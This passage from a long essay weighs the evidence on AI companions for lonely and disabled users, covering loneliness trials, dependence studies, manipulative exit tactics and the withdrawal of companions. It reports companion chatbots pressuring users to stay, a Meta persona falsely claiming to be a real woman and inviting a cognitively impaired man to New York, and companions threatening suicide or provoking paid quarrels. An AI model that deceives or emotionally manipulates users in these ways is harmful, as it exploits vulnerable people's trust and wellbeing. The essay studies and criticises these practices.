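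Pressure from other people also matters. Van der Rijt and colleagues think that casually thanking a toaster becomes degrading once somebody insists on it and wants the thanks to sound sincere. If a care home replaced a resident's visitors with a chatbot and expected her to be grateful for its company, her situation would be much closer to that of Caligula's senators than Leanne's is when she chooses to talk to Jay.

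## What do AI companions do for vulnerable users, and what do they do to them?

The arguments about dignity so far apply whether Jay makes Leanne happier or lonelier. The case for taking him away usually depends on his effect on her, because companies and governments restrict companions in the belief that they harm people like her. Several randomised trials now provide relevant evidence. Researchers randomly assign participants to use a chatbot or do something else, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. However, most participants were students or ordinary adults, and the more vulnerable the users, the less evidence there is.

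### Less lonely than what?

The best-supported benefit is short-term relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people chatted with a companion daily for a week, and their loneliness fell during a session by an estimated 7.6 points, from an average of 36.6. Chatting with a companion helped as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube, apparently because users felt heard. But the relief didn't build up from one session to the next. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who co-wrote the study, reviews the field in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

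Longer trials have mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, a month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less (both coefficients were −0.02). Because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

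The comparisons between groups are more reliable. People given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than people who chose their own (0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage faded among heavy users.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games such as Wordle. Participants used one or the other for at least ten minutes a day. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

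*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial of first-year students. Some texted an unfamiliar classmate every day, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam eased bad moods more than the journal did, but only the students who texted a classmate became less lonely. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the classmates' did, yet students were more likely to reply with empathy to a classmate. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and Leanne has no way to support Jay. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

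Students who received Flourish, a wellness app, benefited from it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that loneliness fell in both the treatment and control groups during the semester, but faster in the treatment group. Flourish is meant to improve mental health, so the result may not apply to an app marketed for romance.

The newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), blocked ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group met more people in person and became slightly less lonely, and a difference remained two weeks after the block ended. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT. The group's mood and general wellbeing did not improve.

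| Trial | Participants and length | Alternative to the chatbot | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | None, since everyone used one | Fell very slightly, cause unknown |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, of whom 155 finished, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | A journal, or texting a classmate | Same as the journal, worse than the classmate |
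| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | University students, during a semester | No app | Fell faster with the app |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Giving up AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI |

How much an AI companion helps depends heavily on what the person would otherwise have. A chatbot built for wellbeing can do better than no help at all, an ordinary friendly one does about as well as a game or a diary, and a person does better. Colin lost his evening support to funding cuts and has no classmate to text, so the relevant comparison for him is with what he would be doing at nine o'clock without a chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, suggests that AI companions might be more valuable for isolated people such as some older adults.

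The deactivation trial is also weak evidence for removing companions. About 84% of its participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who would not give up a companion for that amount, and they would probably suffer most from losing one.

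### Why heavy users are lonelier

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end (a coefficient of 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent (0.10). These figures adjust for participants' starting scores, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so the figures are open to several explanations.

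Loneliness may drive people to chatbots, and chatbots may make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Both could happen to the same person, each making the other worse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over a year and found some evidence for both. An increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict weaker connection. The researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. But in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, one of them, Dunn, calls the possible effect of chatbots on loneliness the more surprising and important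 of the two findings.

A third cause can produce the same pattern, such as a stroke, a bereavement or the loss of a support worker, which may leave someone both lonelier and with more time to spend on an app. Selection can produce it too. If people delete their companion once life improves, the remaining users will be lonelier on average even if the app helped everybody.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, shows how hard these explanations are to separate. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. People who were still using chatbots intensively did have lower wellbeing, and time spent with other people seemed to account for much of the link. More intensive use went with less time with others (−0.17),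 and more time with others went with higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect of about −0.02.

Nearly two-thirds of the original users are missing from that result, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so it can't show which came first. Someone might have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. Still, lost time with people is the most plausible route to harm in these studies, and a supporter can watch for it. Under Leanne's arrangement with Priya and Tom, missing two discos in a row already triggers a review.

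### Wanting it more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can crave a thing they no longer enjoy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Several team members work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

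Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces a reply. The researchers trained a vector, v, that can be added to these numbers to make the replies show more friendly self-disclosure, simulated emotion and interest in the user. They added λv, with λ ranging from −1 for a cold, formal chatbot to +1 for an extremely warm one. Participants could not easily undo this by telling the chatbot to behave differently, as they might have if the researchers had used a written instruction instead.

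In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet across the month, users of warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were more interested in seeking AI companionship. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, which peaked at a λ of 0.5. The median model released in 2025 had a λ of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are not far from the most appealing level of warmth.

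This attachment brought no measurable gain in health. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health by hardly more. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06). The emotional group was no worse off than a separate group who had chatted only once, but the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have used in more beneficial ways.

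About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Using a warm version instead of a cold one raised that share by about 4 percentage points. Combining a warm version with emotional topics, which is close to what a companion app offers, raised it by about 9 points.

Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency, but it falls short of dependence, which has to harm other parts of life. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when a conversation ended. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been ordinary sadness at the end of something they enjoyed. Other trials suggest that use is not compulsive. Four weeks after the study by Guingrich and Graziano, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 who had played word games. Guingrich and Graziano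 also describe a five-week trial in which people assigned to emotional conversations grew more attached to their chatbots, but not more dependent on them.

However, the trials assigned people a chatbot. Someone who seeks out an AI partner and stays with it for two years may respond quite differently, and the best evidence on such people comes from what they write online.

### What users report

*My Boyfriend is AI* classified 1,506 of the most popular posts in the Reddit community it studied. A quarter described a clear net benefit to the writer's life, and 3% described a net harm. The benefits included less loneliness (12.2%) and better mental health (6.2%). The problems included emotional dependence (9.5%), losing touch with reality (4.6%), avoiding real relationships (4.3%) and suicidal thoughts (1.7%).

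One writer with borderline personality disorder described how exhausting it is to scan every human conversation for signs of contempt. The writer doesn't do this with an AI companion called Solin, and has more energy left for human friends. This is the opposite of the displacement in the Character.AI study, and both effects may be common.

These percentages are shares of posts, so they don't measure how many users are dependent. A person sharing a picture of an AI boyfriend may be desperately lonely without mentioning it. The community is supportive by design, and people who left it disillusioned are unlikely to have written its most popular posts. A language model classified the posts, and its classifications had only moderate agreement with those of a second model.

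Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions with companions. They sorted these by the role the AI played and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, adapted from a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- the companion dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour;
- the person uses it to change their mood;
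- attachment grows over time;
- being without it causes anxiety;
- it disrupts work or relationships;
- attempts to stop fail.

Romantic partners made up 31% of the interactions. Their most common sign was mood change (38%), followed by domination of the person's thoughts (29%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of daily life, which matters most for dependence, was more typical of companions acting as a coach (25%), guardian (19%) or friend (17%). Agarwal and colleagues still name romantic companions as an example of a high-risk role that might need stricter rules, which is doubtful given their own figures.

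The method also doesn't reliably distinguish addiction from infatuation. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, then sat at work blushing and unable to concentrate. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction. Their standard would also classify as addicts most people in the first month of a romance and anyone who plays music to cheer themselves up. The signs that would justify worry are disruption, anxiety and failed attempts to stop, but a Reddit post seldom contains enough about the writer's life to establish them.

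### Autistic users

*Large Language Lovers* suggests that autistic users may be common among people with AI partners. The largest recent study of autistic users' experience, *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, covers ChatGPT use in general. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT on Reddit, X and Tumblr for first-hand accounts by people who identified themselves as autistic.

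Some users asked ChatGPT to help them start tasks they felt unable to begin, or to make a blunt email polite. Others used it in a crisis, including one person who became overwhelmed at a public pool and got help by typing a few words. Several valued not having to mask (suppress autistic traits to fit in). They also felt they could ask a chatbot the same anxious question repeatedly without wearing out the people they loved.

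The same uses carried risks. A chatbot that accepts the user's assumptions can confirm a mistaken self-diagnosis or feed paranoia. One person began running every email through ChatGPT and eventually felt that algorithms were dealing with people on their behalf, which they called "the ultimate masking". Such a person may get on better with colleagues but feel less known by them, and a loneliness questionnaire might not detect this.

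Ma and colleagues collected posts by people who chose to write about ChatGPT, so they cannot estimate how common these experiences are. Their findings also apply only partly to romantic companions. Relief from masking probably applies, since it comes from talking to something that takes no offence, and the danger of constant agreement probably does too. Help with email is mostly irrelevant.

### Older people and people with cognitive impairments

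The evidence for older adults is more encouraging, though weak. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, 168 of whom used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale, usually scored from 3 to 9. The difference was largest among people with few friends and relatives to rely on (1.6 points) and smallest among the well connected (0.7).

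Among users, though, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, even compared with people who used it equally often. This supports treating heavy use and dependence as separate things. The survey was done once, with a non-random sample, so it can't show that AI relieved anyone's loneliness. Less lonely people may simply be more willing to try new things.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for isolated people. Users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. Both findings can be true, since people often seek emotional support because they feel bad, and a retired person chatting over breakfast in Guangzhou may want something different. Isolation alone therefore doesn't determine whether a companion is good or bad for someone.

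Robots have had some success with older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved among the half given an AI care robot relative to the other half. Fifteen older people who repeatedly spent time with another robot, LOVOT, also became less lonely, but that pilot study had no control group. Users of a third robot, Hyodol, showed no statistically significant change. A robot is physically present and may prompt someone to get up or take their medication, so its benefits may not carry over to a text companion.

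None of the randomised trials above set out to recruit people with intellectual disabilities, dementia or severe mental illness. Such trials tend to lose these people anyway, because participants have to consent, chat on a schedule and fill in long questionnaires. The same review mentions a study of a companion robot whose participants included eight outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment. They and older people in London liked the prospect of company but worried about privacy, slow replies and the robot replacing human visitors. Only a minority of the people Meng and colleagues studied used a system for companionship. Interviews on this scale can show how people experience a companion, but cannot measure whether it makes them better or worse off.

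For people with severe mental illness, the evidence of harm is mostly indirect. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded badly to depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm. Some autistic users also worried that companions tended to agree with them. Together, these findings give good reason to fear for someone in a psychotic episode. We don't know how often companions harm people with severe mental illness, or how often they steady them instead.

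### What an average can hide

The average effect of AI companions can be near zero even if some users are greatly affected. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 users become slightly less lonely, by 0.1 standard deviations, and the other 50 become much lonelier, by 1.9. The average effect in a trial would be zero. A regulator who relied on that average would miss 50 people in serious trouble, but hearing only from those 50 might lead the regulator to restrict companions that slightly help the other 950.

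Researchers can look for such people by analysing vulnerable participants separately. Guingrich and Graziano used loneliness, low self-esteem, mental health conditions and similar measures to divide their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives than the less vulnerable group. This is mildly reassuring, but with groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference.

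Trials miss almost all rare harms. If signs of an acute crisis were as common as among ChatGPT's weekly users (0.07%), on average fewer than one of the 981 participants in the four-week trial would have shown them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, accordingly treats dependence-like use and the displacement of human contact as documented in some subgroups, but treats their causal effect on the whole population as still unmeasured.

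Suicide is the gravest of the rare harms, and the evidence about it consists almost entirely of individual accounts. The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death alleges that Character.AI failed to protect him. A settlement would neither prove nor disprove that allegation, and even a finding of negligence would not show how often companions contribute to suicide. The evidence that companions prevent suicide has the same weakness. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped to keep them from killing themselves. They may well be right, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it. These accounts justify careful crisis safeguards, but they cannot establish whether companions cause more deaths than they prevent.

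### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke nearly a decade earlier and had recently got lost while walking in his neighbourhood. Reuters told his story in August 2025, drawing on interviews with his family and on his chat messages.

He began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta, apparently after typing a single letter by accident. Its replies quickly became flirtatious. He said in muddled messages that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, suggested meeting and gave him an address in New York.

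In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in the city. His wife, Linda, was alarmed because he had not lived there for decades and no longer knew anyone in the city. She tried to distract him, their daughter Julie tried to talk him out of it by phone, and the family called the police. The officers said they could not stop him from leaving, so the family put a tracking device in his jacket instead. That evening, hurrying in the dark to catch a train, he fell near a car park on a Rutgers University campus and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

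He died from a fall that could have happened on any errand, but he went out that night for a false reason the chatbot had given him. His case is therefore very different from a competent adult's decision to love a program. He was like the man in Mill's example who does not know that the bridge is unsafe, so stopping him would have been soft paternalism.

Meta had already applied the mildest restriction, a line at the top of the chat stating that AI generated the messages. The line scrolled out of view as the conversation went on, and the persona's much more appealing claims to be real contradicted it. A notice can correct a mistake only if the person reads, understands and remembers it, and Wongbandue may have been unable to do all three.

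His case is poor evidence about dependence, since Reuters described only a short exchange of messages. It is also poor evidence about cognitive disability in general, because he did not understand that no person was writing the messages, whereas Leanne does. His daughter did not object to a chatbot that pleased him, but she thought he would probably not have believed that a woman was waiting for him in New York if the chatbot had not claimed to be real.

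## Can a choice be free when the product is built to keep the user?

Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a woman who did not exist. Leanne knows that Jay is a program, so nobody can override her choice on the ground that she mistakes him for a real person. But a company can also hold on to users who know all the facts, and this gives supporters of restrictions their best reply to the argument from autonomy. Dignity of risk covers ordinary risks, which may not include a risk that a company designs and profits from. If the company has produced Leanne's wish to keep Jay, respecting her wish may mean little more than respecting the company's. The strength of this reply depends on what the products do to keep people and how well it works.

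### Saying goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave a conversation. In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations, and did so more often in longer ones. A goodbye gives the software a chance to respond before the user leaves.

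The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, said it was leaving and received one last reply. Two people classified these final replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of them used an emotional tactic to keep the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. Flourish, the wellness app that did well in a student trial, produced no such replies, so a chatbot can evidently be friendly without using these tactics.

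To test whether the tactics work, the team asked 1,161 adults to talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with a tactic from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Average messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app (out of 100) |
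|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain farewell | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something unsaid | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral reply. The hint kept them longest, for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral reply. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent in response to all the tactics. Enjoyment explained neither. In 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and more than two-fifths were polite about it.

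Competition might discourage the crudest tactics, since people who read the clinging or coercive replies were much more inclined to quit. But the hint, the most effective tactic, made people no more inclined to quit than the neutral reply did.

An extra minute and a half with the chatbot Jessie is a small loss. The participants were paid, had no attachment to it and said goodbye because they were told to. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether developers asked for the apps' replies or the models learned them in training.

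### Inside a romance

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen shared excerpts from their chats in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation.

In many of their messages, the companions pushed for more closeness or more conversation. One repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it. Another ended its messages with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural stopping point. A third kept returning to sex after the user had objected. One woman's companion would quarrel with her and then block her, and she would use up her free daily messages trying to reconcile, after which she had to pay. When another woman tried to break up with her companion, it said it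 would kill itself if she left.

Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, for the product's benefit rather than the user's. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that such patterns may come from companies training or tuning a model to maximise use, and from the many portrayals of jealous lovers in the text it learns from. The paper points out that human relationships end when people move away, quarrel or die, but a relationship with a companion can continue indefinitely, so the user has to end it and may feel guilty. It quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the conversations stopped.

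These interviews show that such things happen, but not how often. The participants volunteered, some had already posted about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. The company may not be the only one responsible. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. The woman who dated it had not known the book.

### Three ways to undermine a choice

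Owen, a hypothetical 45-year-old with multiple sclerosis, lives alone, has full mental capacity and is usually too exhausted to go out after six. He pays £25 a month for Mara, an AI partner, and says this is the best relationship available to him. His choice might not be free if he believes something false, if the app pressures him in ways that bypass his reasoning, or if a lack of alternatives has shaped what he wants.

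Owen knows that Mara is a program, but he could be wrong about other things. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it would, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". Another woman's companion recommended a restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented, but it still made her feel less lonely.

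A fiction that the user recognises doesn't make her choice less free. On Feinberg's account of voluntary choice, even a real mistake matters only if the decision depends on it. Suppose Owen turns down a week with his sister because his AI companion, Mara, has told him that it is frightened when he is away. That decision depends on a falsehood, and anyone who cares about his autonomy should want to correct the falsehood. His wish to have Mara may not depend on it.

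Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot does little to counter the pressure on them to stay. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond.

Emotional influence doesn't always bypass reason. A friend who asks you to stay because she has had an awful day is giving you a reason, and it is fine for a novelist to end a chapter on a cliffhanger. The hint that Mara has one more thing to say is more troubling because it comes just after Owen has decided to stop, and keeps him there without adding to his enjoyment. It also works better if he doesn't recognize its purpose. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that curiosity is less effective at keeping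 people in the conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

If this happens every night at eleven, Owen may go to bed at midnight and be too tired for physiotherapy the next day. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares such design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. But the pressure overrode Owen's decision to log off, not his decision to have an AI partner. The goodbye experiments measured only how long people stayed in one conversation.

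In the interviews, a 20-year-old autistic man decided to give up the app Kindroid but went back, drawn by the companions' moving faces. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was frightened, but she left. So the pressure can be strong without being irresistible, and the tactic alone doesn't show that a user who stays does so against their will.

The remaining worry is that Owen has few alternatives. Some bioethicists say that disabled people's judgements of their own wellbeing are distorted by "adaptive preferences". *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (Stramondo, 2021) describes these as preferences people hold only because better options are unavailable. Owen's remark isn't a clear example, because he has compared the relationships open to him and put Mara first, and that ranking may be accurate. His preference would be adaptive if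 he had stopped wanting a human partner because he had given up hope of finding one. Even then, taking Mara away would remove the best of his few options without giving him a better one.

The company bears some responsibility if its product reduces those options further. While one of the women in the interviews was visiting her human boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications that asked why she was with someone else and said, "I could be better." If messages like these led Owen to stop answering his friends, the app would help create the isolation that makes Mara his best option.

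### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

Disabled people have reason to distrust this kind of argument, because others have often used it to dismiss what they say. Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, describe a regular failure to give weight to disabled people's testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disability makes people badly off has contributed to denying disabled infants life-saving treatment and to healthcare decisions that give disabled lives less weight.

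A doctor who tells Owen that he only thinks he is happy with Mara may be making the same mistake. If Owen says he is unhappy, the doctor has a reason to intervene. If he says he is happy, the doctor takes it as a sign that he has learned to expect little, so nothing he says could count in favour of his choice. *'You Say You're Happy, but…'* recommends that bioethicists believe disabled people by default, and talk with them openly about impairment and disadvantage.

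This presumption may not hold in particular cases. Stramondo argues that two common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, do not support a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. Someone who thinks Owen's preference is adaptive therefore needs evidence about Owen, such as a friend's report that he used to want a human partner badly and now refuses to discuss it.

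The philosopher Jessica Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to what society owes someone from preferences that are irrational or bad for the person who holds them. A preference can be a poor guide in this sense without being irrational or harmful. Owen's contentment with Mara, for example, doesn't settle what help the council owes him in meeting people.

Owen knows best what his evenings with Mara are like. He may misjudge how a message at eleven o'clock affects his bedtime, but many of the people who stayed to hear what Jessie had to say misjudged such effects too. Suspicion of the product, unlike suspicion of disabled people's preferences, applies equally to every user.

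### Would he still want it without the tactic?

The evidence suggests that a more useful test of Owen's choice is whether he would still endorse the relationship after the company disclosed and removed the tactic. Both steps are necessary. If the company only told him about the hints, he might disapprove of them and still stay up to read them. If it removed them without telling him, he might notice that he was sleeping better but never learn why, so he couldn't consider the tactic when deciding whether to keep paying.

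To test this with Owen, the company could tell him that Mara's messages often hint at something unsaid when he tries to leave, which keeps people talking. It would then turn off the hints for a month and change nothing else. Afterward, someone he trusts would ask whether he still wants Mara. If he says yes, the hints kept him up but did not create his attachment. If he has lost interest, he can cancel, and nobody has to take Mara away from him.

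He might also ask for the tactic to be restored. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that Character.AI hosts a persona called "possessive boyfriend", and some people presumably choose it because they enjoy the drama. A user passes the test if they understand that the jealousy is scripted, have tried the companion without it and prefer the jealous version. The woman whose companion came from a book she didn't know never had the opportunity to make such an informed choice.

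*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to disclosure. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, a companion the researchers had built. Day had hidden instructions either to keep digging into a subject or to get "bored" and change it. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants these instructions, along with the psychological profile and conversational goals the software had written for each of them.

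Their reactions varied. One woman now thought Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. One still preferred the version that dug deeper, because it was better for treating Day as a friend. Twelve of the 22 wanted to set limits themselves, for example by telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired.

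Day made no money from its users, who were paid to take part. A month of short chats is also unlikely to create an attachment like Owen's. The study tested disclosing the tactics but did not systematically remove them. Still, it shows that people can learn how a companion steers them and differ on whether they mind.

A critic could object that Owen's endorsement may be a product of the tactic. If Mara has told him for two years that it needs him, a month without those messages may not undo the effect. A longer trial would reduce this limitation but not remove it. Many human couples would also fail the test, since few people who heard a full account of how their partner gets their way would approve of all of it. For both reasons, a doubtful result should count against the tactic and not against Owen's access to Mara.

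### Rules for the company or limits on the user

A conduct rule governs what a company may do to its users, while an access rule governs who may use the product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* offers a way to choose between them by comparing a companion both with having none and with having a better-designed one. If Owen is worse off with the present Mara than he would be with a Mara that let him go to bed, that supports changing the design. Only evidence that he would be better off with no companion could support removing Mara. The goodbye experiments provide evidence for changing the design. A rule against manipulative replies would also help a recently widowed accountant who finds it as hard to log off as Owen does, and no one would have to assess either of them.

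Regulators have already placed limits on dating platforms, which also profit from loneliness, without stopping lonely people from using them. Chen and Hiniker recount that some platforms tried to get people to return or subscribe by notifying them that somebody liked them. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Match Group over the practice, and the resulting order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

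Chen and Hiniker recommend that AI companions let users leave without resistance and match the intimacy the user shows instead of always escalating it. Their interviews also support rules against threats of self-harm and against quarrels that use up a paid allowance of messages. Karpas reports that most recent US state bills focus on transparency and disclosure instead, although some laws address manipulation.

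Enforcement should depend on what the companion does, since it may be impossible to prove that anyone at the company intended it. A regulator could repeat the goodbye audit fairly cheaply. The two people who classified the replies agreed almost perfectly on most of the apps, so identifying the tactics is not just a matter of personal opinion. But an audit of goodbyes would miss pressure that builds up over months, and companies could learn to behave well only at the moment the regulator checks. Regulators would also need to test longer conversations and listen to complaints from users.

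### When the attraction is the value

Some of what keeps Owen with Mara may be impossible to remove without spoiling the relationship. He likes Mara because it is warm, remembers his bad days and answers when pain wakes him at three in the morning, and these qualities also make it hard to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* acknowledges that the features that make AI companions good at companionship can also be sources of harm.

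Memory, for example, made one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study feel that her companion cared about her, because it mentioned small details from much earlier conversations. Day's memory pleased one participant, who enjoyed being asked how work had gone, but unsettled another, who said no friend would remember so much. Yun and colleagues found that participants took memory as the strongest sign that Day had a mind of its own. A company could delete Mara's memory to weaken Owen's attachment, but he would then have to explain his illness again every evening.

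The test of endorsement can't settle such cases, because a Mara with no warmth or memory would be a different companion. Owen might say he wouldn't want that companion without having been manipulated, just as a husband might say he wouldn't still love his wife if she were cold and forgot his name. When a person is attracted by the same quality he values, the risk is much closer to the ordinary risk of loving someone, and the case for leaving the choice to Owen is stronger.

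Still, these qualities come in degrees. The chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested were most appealing at a moderate level of warmth, and a company can choose the level that keeps users longest, which may not be the level they would choose themselves. It could instead give Owen control, as many of Day's users wanted, over how warm Mara is, what it remembers and whether it can message him first. He might try a cooler Mara for a week, find it dull and turn the warmth back up.

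## What happens when a companion is taken away?

Owen can experiment with Mara's warmth because he can always turn it back up. If the company made Mara cold for everybody, or closed the app, he couldn't undo the change. In either case Mara would have been withdrawn, which here means that a company, a law or a carer, rather than the user, removes a companion or markedly alters it.

*Disrupted Companionship* lists 30 disruptions by companies between February 2023 and May 2026, from full closures to caps on messages. Fifteen were due to safety, law or an outside party's rules, and 11 to money or company strategy. Twenty came without adequate warning, and 22 without practical help such as a way to export conversations.

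### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, and the company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without notice. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Users who had never paid for the feature also complained that their companions' personalities had changed, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

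De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They compared 3,072 posts from Reddit's Replika communities before the change with 9,721 after it. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point in the same weeks of 2022. It also fell after a routine Replika update that June, so general discontent with updates does not explain the rise.

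Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%), and posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321. The team read 100 of the posts that its software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 tied it to the complete loss of the companion.

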